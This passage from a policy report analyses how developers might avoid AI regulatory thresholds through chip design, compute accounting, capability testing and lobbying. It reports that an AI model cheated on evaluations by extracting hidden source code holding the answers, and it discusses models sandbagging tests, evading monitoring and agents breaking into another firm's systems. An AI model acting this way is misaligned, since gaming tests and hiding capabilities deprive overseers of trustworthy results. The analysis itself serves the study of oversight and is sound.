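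Estimates of how many of these chips Nvidia sold are rough because its filings report revenue, not unit sales of each chip. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year, worth $1 billion, and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. The October revision of the export limits came before the 2024 deliveries could begin. In mid-2024, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia would ship more than a million H20s that year, for about $12 billion. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in April 2025, which would be about 380,000 chips at the same price. Nvidia includes RTX 4090D sales in its gaming revenue and does not report them separately.

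That April quarter also shows the risk of building a product around an export limit. Nvidia could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s and took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments. It had designed the chip for China, and few customers elsewhere wanted it because they could buy faster chips.

### Compliance or circumvention

Nvidia said in 2022 that the A800 met the government's clear test for reduced export control and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit. On this view, companies may sell whatever falls within a published limit, and lawmakers should expect them to design to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security came close to agreeing in 2023. When a commenter argued that companies' compliance programmes made further controls unnecessary, the bureau replied that such programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written". This implied that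 if the rules failed to cover something dangerous, the remedy was to change them.

In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular cut-off in a way that let China do AI, she would control it the next day. The objection to such redesigns is that the limit serves a purpose, here keeping advanced AI out of the Chinese military's hands, and a company that knows the purpose should not help a customer undermine it. Yet Raimondo also said that month that Nvidia could and should sell AI chips to China, as long as they were not the most powerful ones. A company trying to follow her wishes would still have needed a numerical limit to know which chips it could sell.

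The compliance view seems right about who was at fault for the A800 and H800. The bureau applied the rule only to chips that reached both levels, so processing speed, the most important quantity for AI, had no limit of its own. Nvidia could comply fully and still sell chips that trained models almost as well.

The H20 is harder to judge. Nvidia gave up most of the processing speed that the 2023 rule was meant to restrict, and the main complaint about the chip was that it could be used to run models, a different use that had become far more important by 2025. That looks more like a change in what the government wanted to prevent than a defeat of the rule's original purpose. The government took 16 months after Raimondo's warning to restrict the H20, and by then a new administration was in office.

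### From the H20 to the H200

The administration soon loosened the 2025 restriction. In July it told Nvidia it would license the H20, and officials then asked for 15% of the revenue. In December, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, it agreed to let the company sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, as Lau and colleagues recount. The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20.

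The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this decision into effect on 15 January 2026. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second now get case-by-case review instead of a likely refusal. The rule lists the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, less than 1% under the limit. AMD launched it long before the limit existed, so the bureau appears to have set the limits to include chips already on the market.

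Several conditions make it difficult to design a new chip to fall just under this limit. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule. The applicant must explain any change in the chip's specifications since launch. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, so the bureau no longer relies on the maker's stated specifications. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers.

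The effect on trade has been slight so far. The Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, according to licensing records described by Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia said in November that it had since halted H200 shipments to China.

### Renting the chips instead

A Chinese company that cannot import a restricted chip may be able to rent time on one in another country, and then the chip's specification hardly matters. In its October 2023 rule, the bureau cited reports of Chinese companies using data centres abroad and asked cloud providers for advice on further regulation. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, as data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers.

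Many companies believed they could legally export chips to third countries to serve Chinese companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier guidance from the US Bureau of Industry and Security that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The bureau now maintains that its 2023 rule had already prohibited such exports. National Law Review treats that claim with open disbelief.

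An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule came 37 months after the bureau first described the problem in print, while the bureau had needed only 12 months to replace the bandwidth test.

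The new rule also has a numerical limit. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters and data-centre operators need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates this to about 750 H100s or H200s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would come to about 32 million TPP. Operators that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

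Morrison Foerster, a law firm, is already advising operators with several sites to consider whether the limit applies to those sites jointly, and whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. The rule counts "linked" data centres together, meaning those networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. That should make it hard to split one large training run between two sites, because the sites would have to be linked. A customer that only wanted to run finished models could more easily rent 700 chips at each of several unlinked sites.

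## Keeping a model below a training-compute threshold

A training-compute threshold applies to the computation that goes into a whole model rather than to a single chip, as an export limit does. A developer that wants to stay below the threshold first has to know which operations count, because a modern model uses compute at several stages. The developer pre-trains the model on a huge collection of text, then fine-tunes it on smaller sets of carefully chosen examples. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. Other models may write some of the training material, known as synthetic data, or grade the answers. After release, the model uses inference compute every time it responds.

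A model's training-compute total can depend heavily on which operations a rule counts. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and only 10^11 to learn from it, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre. A rule that counted only the learning would miss more than 99% of that compute. The imbalance is smaller for language models, but they also generate many attempts during reinforcement learning.

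### What the EU and the US states count

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations applies to "cumulative" training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a provider privately generates 100 samples of synthetic data and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. The guidelines also treat any further development after the start of a model's large pre-training run as part of the same model, so a provider can't reset the count by giving an update a new name.

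California's SB 53 has a higher threshold than the EU, at 10^26 operations. The law counts compute from the original training and any later fine-tuning or modifications, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. It doesn't address the other items in the EU guidance.

| Computation | EU guidance | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's own fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
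| Generating synthetic data | Counts, unless the data are public | No specific provision |
| Training an earlier model whose weights go into the new one | Counts | Probably counts, as original training |
| Training a "teacher" model whose outputs train the new one | Does not count | No specific provision |
| Training a separate model to grade answers | Does not count | No specific provision |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | Do not count | No specific provision |
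| Answering users after release | Does not count | No specific provision |

New York's legislature addressed one of these gaps in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. That version also covered models trained on a frontier model's outputs, if the training cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

Developers can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed used. They can also use the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the total number of operations, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens would take about 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the American threshold. That run would last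 about 56 days on 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and 40% utilisation.

The two methods often disagree. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The European Commission therefore accepts any method that the provider honestly believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider that reports 0.9 × 10^25 could have used 1.17 × 10^25 and still be within that margin. The guidance doesn't allow a provider to subtract 30% from a figure it believes, but an inspector would find it hard to prove that a provider had done so.

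*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU rule and President Biden's 2023 executive order both relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them. Erben and colleagues suggest asking for both estimates and looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. Because honest developers with better methods would also produce such models, unusual performance could justify an inquiry but would hardly be enough to prove under-reporting.

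In the EU, a provider can face the extra duties even if its model stays below the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model, although its training took only 10^24 operations.

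### Four ways to get the same capability from less counted compute

A developer can always stay below a compute threshold by training a weaker model, but governments face a harder problem if it can train an equally capable model with less compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) analyses four techniques that might allow this: fine-tuning, model reuse, model expansion and extra inference. In each case the developer uses fewer counted operations, so its reports can be accurate while the danger that worried lawmakers remains. The paper's estimates come from experiments that other researchers designed for other purposes, mostly on small models.

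If a rule counts only the original training run, a developer could pre-train to just below the threshold, then add a large amount of further training and call it fine-tuning. Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, did not say whether such training counted. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting this training once it exceeded 15% of the original compute. They chose 15% because a model's prediction error varies by about 1% from run to run, so a 2% improvement is probably real. Under the scaling law they use, a published formula relating compute to prediction error, a 2% improvement takes about 14.4% more compute (0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144).

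Newer evidence has weakened the case for the 15% cut-off. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek spent about 20% of its R1 model's compute after pre-training, mainly to improve its reasoning. They also describe a much smaller model whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% with only about 2% more compute. The cut-off would miss this second case because it is based on average prediction error, which may change little when a model gains one important skill. The EU and California count all of a developer's own fine-tuning, so shifting compute from pre-training to fine-tuning gains a developer little under either rule.

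An outside company has more room to add compute. Under the EU guidance, someone who modifies another firm's model normally becomes responsible for the result only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. If the original model took 0.9 × 10^25 operations to train, an independent company could add 0.29 × 10^25, for a total of 1.19 × 10^25, and apparently neither firm would have the duties that apply above 10^25. The European Commission calls the one-third test indicative, and would treat the modification as the original provider's if the outside company were acting on that provider's behalf.

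Model reuse is potentially a much larger loophole. In distillation, a new "student" model learns from the outputs of an older and usually larger teacher. Related methods use a trained program to speed up the reinforcement learning of a new one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse could reduce training compute by a factor of up to about ten, but their evidence is uneven. Some of it concerns how much smaller the student is, rather than how much less compute its training took. The figure of 9.58 times fewer steps for one method comes from a 2018 experiment with reinforcement-learning agents, not language models. In the language-model experiment they plot, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction.

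Apple researchers led by Dan Busbridge found in a systematic 2025 study that distillation beats ordinary training, up to a point, when the teacher already exists or will train several students. If a developer must train a teacher for a single student, it does better to train the student directly. Distillation therefore saves a lot of compute for a firm that already has a strong model or can lawfully use someone else's, but little for a firm starting from nothing.

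Whether a developer can use distillation to stay below a compute threshold depends on how the law treats the teacher model. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a student below the threshold. The EU guidance doesn't count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total, although a teacher that the firm also relied on to provide its services might itself count as being on the market. California's law covers a developer once it starts training a model above 10^26 operations, whether or not it releases the model, so keeping the teacher unreleased would not help there. A state-control trigger based on training would also apply to an unreleased teacher. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would extend to students that learned in substantial part from a restricted model.

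**Model expansion.** A developer can also enlarge a trained model by adding new parameters and continuing to train it. Because part of the larger model is already trained, it learns faster than a model of the same size trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos give compute savings of 20–76%. The highest figure comes from DeiT-B, an image-recognition model. The same method saved 59.9% on a small language model and 39.2% on another, while other methods saved between about 22% and 55%. No frontier developer has published a comparable test on a model near 10^26 operations, so savings at the top of the range are possible but unconfirmed at that scale.

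A developer can train a model with less compute and make up for it by using more compute at inference. The model can write out a longer chain of reasoning, or produce many answers and select the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute could reduce the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. For mathematics and coding, they think using 100,000 to a million times the normal inference compute could reduce it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

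Developers have widely used extra inference compute since OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) points out that neither the EU threshold nor Biden's order imposed requirements based on inference compute. Ansari gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 training operations without extra inference but only 10^24 with it. This example repeats the earlier hundredfold estimate and is not a new measurement. Newer work therefore supports the claim that inference compute can replace some training compute, but not the exact rate. Reasoning models also learn much of their skill through reinforcement learning, and the compute used for it counts toward the threshold under the EU guidance.

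### A planned run of 3 × 10^26 operations

A developer that plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations and faces a limit of 10^26 would need to cut its compute by at least two-thirds.

| Substitute | Estimated saving | Operations left |
|---|---|---|
| Model expansion, low estimate | 20% | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| Model expansion, highest language-model result | 59.9% | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Model expansion, image-model result | 76% | 0.72 × 10^26 |
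| Distillation, plotted language-model result | 60% | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Model reuse, upper estimate | 90% | 0.3 × 10^26 |

A 76% saving would bring the developer well below the limit, but a 20% saving would leave it at nearly two and a half times the limit. The best language-model results for expansion and distillation would also leave it above the limit. Combining techniques might close the gap, but multiplying their savings together could overstate the total, because the experiments tested the techniques separately and the gains may overlap.

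Even a large compute saving helps for only a limited time. Training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. If a developer's planned compute kept growing at that rate, a one-off saving of 20% would keep it below a fixed limit for less than two months, a saving of 76% for about a year, and a tenfold saving for about a year and a half.

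The developer could also cut the training run to 0.9 × 10^26 operations and compensate with extra inference. If Pistillo and Villalobos's hundredfold estimate scales down smoothly, each answer would need roughly three to six times as much compute. The total increase would be small for a few answers but large for a mass-market chatbot. Suppose a normal answer takes 10^15 operations and the developer has to use five times as many. The extra inference would cancel out the 2.1 × 10^26 operations saved in training after about 50 billion answers. OpenAI said in mid-2025 that ChatGPT was handling about 2.5 billion prompts a day, so a service of that size would use up the saving in about three weeks.

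A laboratory that used the model mainly for its own research would run far fewer and more valuable queries, so it could keep using extra compute per query to make up for less training compute for much longer than a company with many customers. Governments may well worry most about this kind of use, since a model can help build its successor without having any customers.

### When several runs count as one

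A developer could also try to split training across separate runs, sites or companies. Whether this reduces the compute that legally counts toward the threshold depends on the aggregation rule, which determines when to count them as one.

The EU counts training compute per model. If a developer trains two versions with 0.6 × 10^25 operations each and merges their weights, the merged model counts as 1.2 × 10^25. Splitting the work between data centres doesn't lower the total, and neither does hiring a contractor, because the European Commission counts development done on the provider's behalf. If a consortium commissions a model from several organisations, its coordinator is usually the provider, though the Commission would decide case by case. A company that starts from someone else's weights and becomes the provider of the new model must count the compute used to produce those weights.

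California also applies its compute test to one model at a time. Its separate test for large developers adds the revenue of affiliates, according to PolicyRisk, but not the compute of different models. Neither system adds up the compute of separate models that work together. A developer could train two specialised models with 0.9 × 10^26 operations each, sell them as one product, and have no model above California's threshold. Only a trigger based on the whole company would count the combined 1.8 × 10^26 operations.

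Dividing one training run between distant sites used to be hard because the chips had to exchange results constantly. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, explain that newer low-communication methods let groups of chips exchange results much less often, in some cases by a factor of 500. They conclude that these methods make it significantly more feasible to split a run to avoid oversight, but they are unsure how likely anyone is to try. Splitting a run would not change the total compute counted under EU or California law. But each cloud provider could see only part of the run, which would make regulators even more dependent on the developer's own report.

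American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and must add together transactions in one day that they know are by or for the same person. Federal law also makes it a crime to split up transactions to evade the report, known as structuring, even if the money is legal. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year, but prosecutors must still prove that the defendant meant to evade the report.

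The EU AI Act and SB 53 have no equivalent offence. They can penalise a developer that fails to meet its duties once its model is above the threshold, but not one that arranges its work to keep every model below it. A compute version of the structuring offence would fill that gap, but it would be harder to apply. Someone who deposits $9,000 on each of three successive days may have little innocent explanation, whereas AI developers have good reasons to use several sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Kryś and colleagues expect the practice to spread because developers struggle to get enough electricity in one place.

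Prosecutors would need evidence of purpose, and the most likely source would again be a developer's planning records. Under the EU guidance, providers are already expected to estimate compute before a large run begins and to document their assumptions, which might preserve some of that evidence. An offence of this kind would also have to exclude developers that just trained a smaller model, in the same way that a bank customer who deposits less money isn't guilty of structuring.

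### Whether developers have avoided the thresholds

The clearest evidence so far is of developers crossing the thresholds. In a database kept by the research institute Epoch AI, Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10^25 operations at the end of 2024 and none above 10^26. By June 2025 Epoch had identified more than 30 models above 10^25, from 12 developers. It estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was well above 10^26. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 because the existing one would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

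These counts are more than a year old and don't show how many developers kept their models below the threshold. But so many companies have exceeded 10^25 that widespread avoidance seems unlikely. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also signed the EU's code of practice, which includes commitments for models with systemic risk. Anthropic published its plan for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, before the law took effect.

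Some capable models fall below the thresholds for reasons that have little to do with regulation. DeepSeek's V3 activates 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek released it eight months before the EU duties applied, and would have wanted to save compute under any law because it was training on the slower H800s.

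Epoch estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5, released the month before, had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Previously, each major GPT model had used more than the last. Epoch attributed the drop, which could look like an attempt to stay below a threshold, to commercial reasons. By its account, OpenAI had found that additional reinforcement learning on a smaller model produced more improvement, for the same money, than another very large pre-training run. Doing as much reinforcement learning on a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and chips than OpenAI could spare while competitors were releasing new models. Epoch inferred this from outside the company, and expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6.

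The timing also makes it less likely that OpenAI was trying to stay below a threshold. No American rule with a threshold of 10^26 was in force when it released GPT-5, because Trump had revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and California's governor did not sign SB 53 until late September. GPT-5 was almost certainly above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so using less compute than GPT-4.5 did not help OpenAI avoid the EU's rules.

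A better test is what a developer does with the compute it saves. Erben and colleagues note that AI companies have tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models rather than to spend less. A company that stopped doing this just below 10^26 would look suspicious, and what it used in place of more training would also be informative. Distillation produces a small model that is cheap to run, so a company has reason to use it even without a threshold. Extra inference on a mass-market service can cost more than the training it replaces, so a company that made that trade just below a legal limit would have trouble explaining it as a way to save money.

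## Staying below a threshold based on tested capabilities

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, but can only find out what the model can do by testing it. A trigger based on capabilities therefore leaves lawmakers more to decide than a compute limit does. They would have to choose a danger, such as help with cyberattacks, find tests that reveal it, set a level that counts as passing, and say who runs the tests and when.

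*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that capabilities are a better guide to danger than compute. They are also easier to measure than risk itself, which depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society has prepared. The paper recommends compute as a first filter and capabilities as the main trigger for extra safety measures. So far the best evidence on capability thresholds comes from those AI companies have written for themselves.

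OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework has two levels for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. One way a model can qualify as Critical in cybersecurity is by finding unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and building working attacks on them, all without human help. No single test score corresponds to that definition. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI assessed its GPT-6 Astra model. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training. OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI then had to judge whether the results together amounted to Critical.

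### Where developers have discretion

A model's score depends on how hard the testers try to draw out its abilities, for example by giving it better tools or more time. Anthropic's original 2023 policy set numbers for this effort, such as spending 1% of compute on it. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company replaced them in 2024 with a general requirement to match the effort it would expect from an adversary, because specific methods can become outdated. The general requirement may well be better science, but it would be harder for an outsider to check.

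Testers must also choose which version of a model to test. OpenAI's published Astra results reflect the access it gives to approved cyber defenders. This was the cautious choice, because the default version refuses more requests and would have looked less capable.

The timing of tests matters because developers keep improving a model after its main training run. In 2024 Anthropic raised the amount of later improvement that would require a full reassessment from three months' worth to six, saying the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. But Anthropic (2026) reports that laboratory studies of biological risk take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

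A company may also use a model internally long before releasing it, or never release it. Anthropic's public risk reports must cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. They must cover other internal models only if Anthropic itself decides they pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports. If a state-control trigger depended on tests required only before release, a developer could avoid the trigger by keeping its best model for its own research.

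Developers sometimes also rely on earlier findings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 assesses the model partly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, which was more capable overall. This saves work, but any mistake in assessing Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5.

### One model with three scores

How testers score a result can matter as much as the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

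| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If a trigger had been set at 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been well below it by METR's standard method and above it by either of the other two. METR called none of the three estimates robust. It relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

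METR's standard method, which counts all cheating as failure, makes sense for measuring honest work, and METR did not choose it to help OpenAI. The lowest estimate put GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. But the method could be a mistake for a trigger concerned with danger, because it lowers a model's score for breaking into a test's hidden files, even though doing so shows some skill at breaking into things.

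### How OpenAI and Anthropic treated their own thresholds

OpenAI has mostly been cautious. In late 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* said the company was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra and was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, it designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models at that level.

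The designation had real but limited drawbacks for OpenAI. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, and at first offered the model's advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers. It also warned that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). But OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough, and it began releasing the model on 3 September. A Critical rating also signals to customers that a model is very capable.

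Concealment would have been awkward anyway. During a cyber evaluation in July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both the incident and Astra's early results as reasons for stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns help for people with basic technical training. In May 2025, the company activated its safeguards for this threshold, known as ASL-3, as a precaution because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity", in which its models pass most of the quick tests but passing them does not prove that someone could build a weapon with their help.

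Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but concluded that it had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had revised that threshold two weeks earlier. The old wording focused on assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies. To cross the threshold under the new wording, a model must be able to replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a team would otherwise need to recruit.

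Mythos 5 might have met the threshold as previously worded. Anthropic said the revision better reflected the threat it was worried about. It also had little to gain from a false result, because crossing the threshold would mainly have meant extending existing protections to more uses. Still, a government could hardly let a company rewrite a trigger for state control two weeks before reporting a result against it.

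Until February 2026, crossing Anthropic's highest thresholds could have had much more serious consequences for the company. It had committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied a pause if it could not build them in time. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He adds that he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

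Anthropic removed the pledge on 24 February. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead over every competitor. The change at first worried Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but they came to prefer it to a promise that the company would probably not have kept, partly because the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a threshold had been crossed. Others doubted the testing itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model but wrote that the process behind it "is breaking down".

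Both companies treated uncertainty as a reason for caution when the consequence was stronger safeguards or a few weeks' delay. When the consequence might have been a years-long pause, Karnofsky felt pressure to find that models were below the threshold, and Anthropic eventually removed the consequence. A company could not remove a consequence set by law, so the pressure on its testers would remain. State control would also be a bigger loss than a pause, because the owners might never get the company back.

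Uncertainty would probably help the firm, too. OpenAI could act on a finding that it "cannot rule out" a capability because stricter security was affordable. A government would probably need firmer proof to take over a company, if only to defend the decision in court.

### When under-reporting pays

Let B be the value to a firm of avoiding state control, p the probability that the government detects and proves a false result, and F everything the firm would lose if that happened. F includes the control it had hoped to avoid. A firm that cares only about money will under-report when:

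B > p × F

Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and its owners expect state control to cost them 30% of that, so the benefit of avoiding it, B, is $150 billion. If the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty, F, would have to be at least $1.5 trillion to deter them, which is three times the value of the company. The FRONTIER Act's penalty of $10 million a day comes to $3.65 billion a year.

Shareholders normally cannot lose more than their shares are worth, which limits the penalty, F. Even losing the whole company would deter them only if the government's chance of proving the deception, p, were at least as high as L, the fraction of the company's value that they expect to lose to state control. If L were 30%, p would have to be at least 30%, whatever the company's size.

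Managers may see it differently, because they risk prison and shareholders generally don't. Many employees also care about safety, and any of them could report a falsified result. But a result can be too low without anyone falsifying it, for example if a team tried less hard than it could have or chose the more convenient of two defensible scoring methods. Dishonesty would then be very hard to prove, so p could be close to zero even if the government suspected that the result was wrong.

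### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Volkswagen is the best-known case of a company that built a product to pass an official test. From the 2009 model year, it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that turned the pollution controls fully on when it detected a laboratory emissions test and reduced them on the road. The US Environmental Protection Agency exposed the scheme in September 2015, and Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Fines, settlements and repairs cost the company more than €30 billion.

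Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, discovered this outside the official test by putting portable instruments on diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. The company spent more than a year blaming technical problems before it admitted what it had done.

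A very large F did not deter Volkswagen, presumably because those responsible thought p was small or did not expect to bear F themselves. An AI developer might have even less reason to fear detection. The researchers could test a car that anyone could buy against a precise legal limit, whereas outsiders cannot test a model that a developer keeps for internal use. There is also no agreed way to measure whether a model can replace a weapons specialist. After a public release, millions of users might discover abilities that the developer had missed or hidden, but by then the firm would have avoided control for some time.

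A future AI model might also underperform on a test without any instruction from its developer, and the company might honestly believe the misleading score. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise a test, but METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol was often aware of its situation and reasoned about how METR was evaluating it.

### Outside and embedded evaluators

Independent testers have less reason to want a low result, but they currently depend heavily on the developer. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR tested an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, under the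 same terms.

Anthropic gives outside reviewers of its risk reports more freedom. They cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they can publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information. But Anthropic is required to commission a review only if it has concluded that a model crosses its threshold for automated AI research and has also removed important information from the public report. If Anthropic wrongly concluded that a model was below the threshold, it would not have to commission the review that might have caught the mistake. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, has been able to request a review in other cases.

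Embedded evaluators would work inside the company with continuing access to its models and records. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to this in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. The evaluators could see which version the company had tested, how hard the testers had tried and what its staff were using internally. METR argues that some checks are impossible without that kind of access, such as checking whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring.

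This is probably the best available way to raise p, but it would work only if the evaluators could report to the government without the company's approval and the company could not replace them for reporting unwelcome results. The FRONTIER Act would leave each developer to hire its own licensed verifier.

For estimates of risk, Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors each judge one step towards a biological attack, such as acquiring the material or releasing it, instead of the overall danger. An assessor who saw only one step would find it harder to steer the final result. But none of these arrangements would settle how to interpret an ambiguous test. Even an evaluator with full access and no stake in the outcome would have had to choose between 11.3, 71 and more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, unless the rule already specified how to count cheating.

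## Lobbying to set, move or blur the threshold

A developer can also try to change the rule itself, ideally while lawmakers are still writing it. It might ask for a higher threshold so that fewer firms reach it, a different metric, such as revenue instead of compute, or a second condition that firms must also meet before the rule applies. It might want a key term left undefined so that it can argue the term doesn't cover its own model. Or it might ask for a national rule that demands less than local laws and overrides them. American lawyers call the override pre-emption.

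No AI company has yet had to lobby against a trigger for outright state control. The best-documented case of a firm helping to move a threshold, including what happened afterwards, comes from banking.

### The $50 billion bank threshold

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 put bank groups with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision by the Federal Reserve. They had to undergo stress tests, hold enough assets they could sell quickly, and plan for their own failure.

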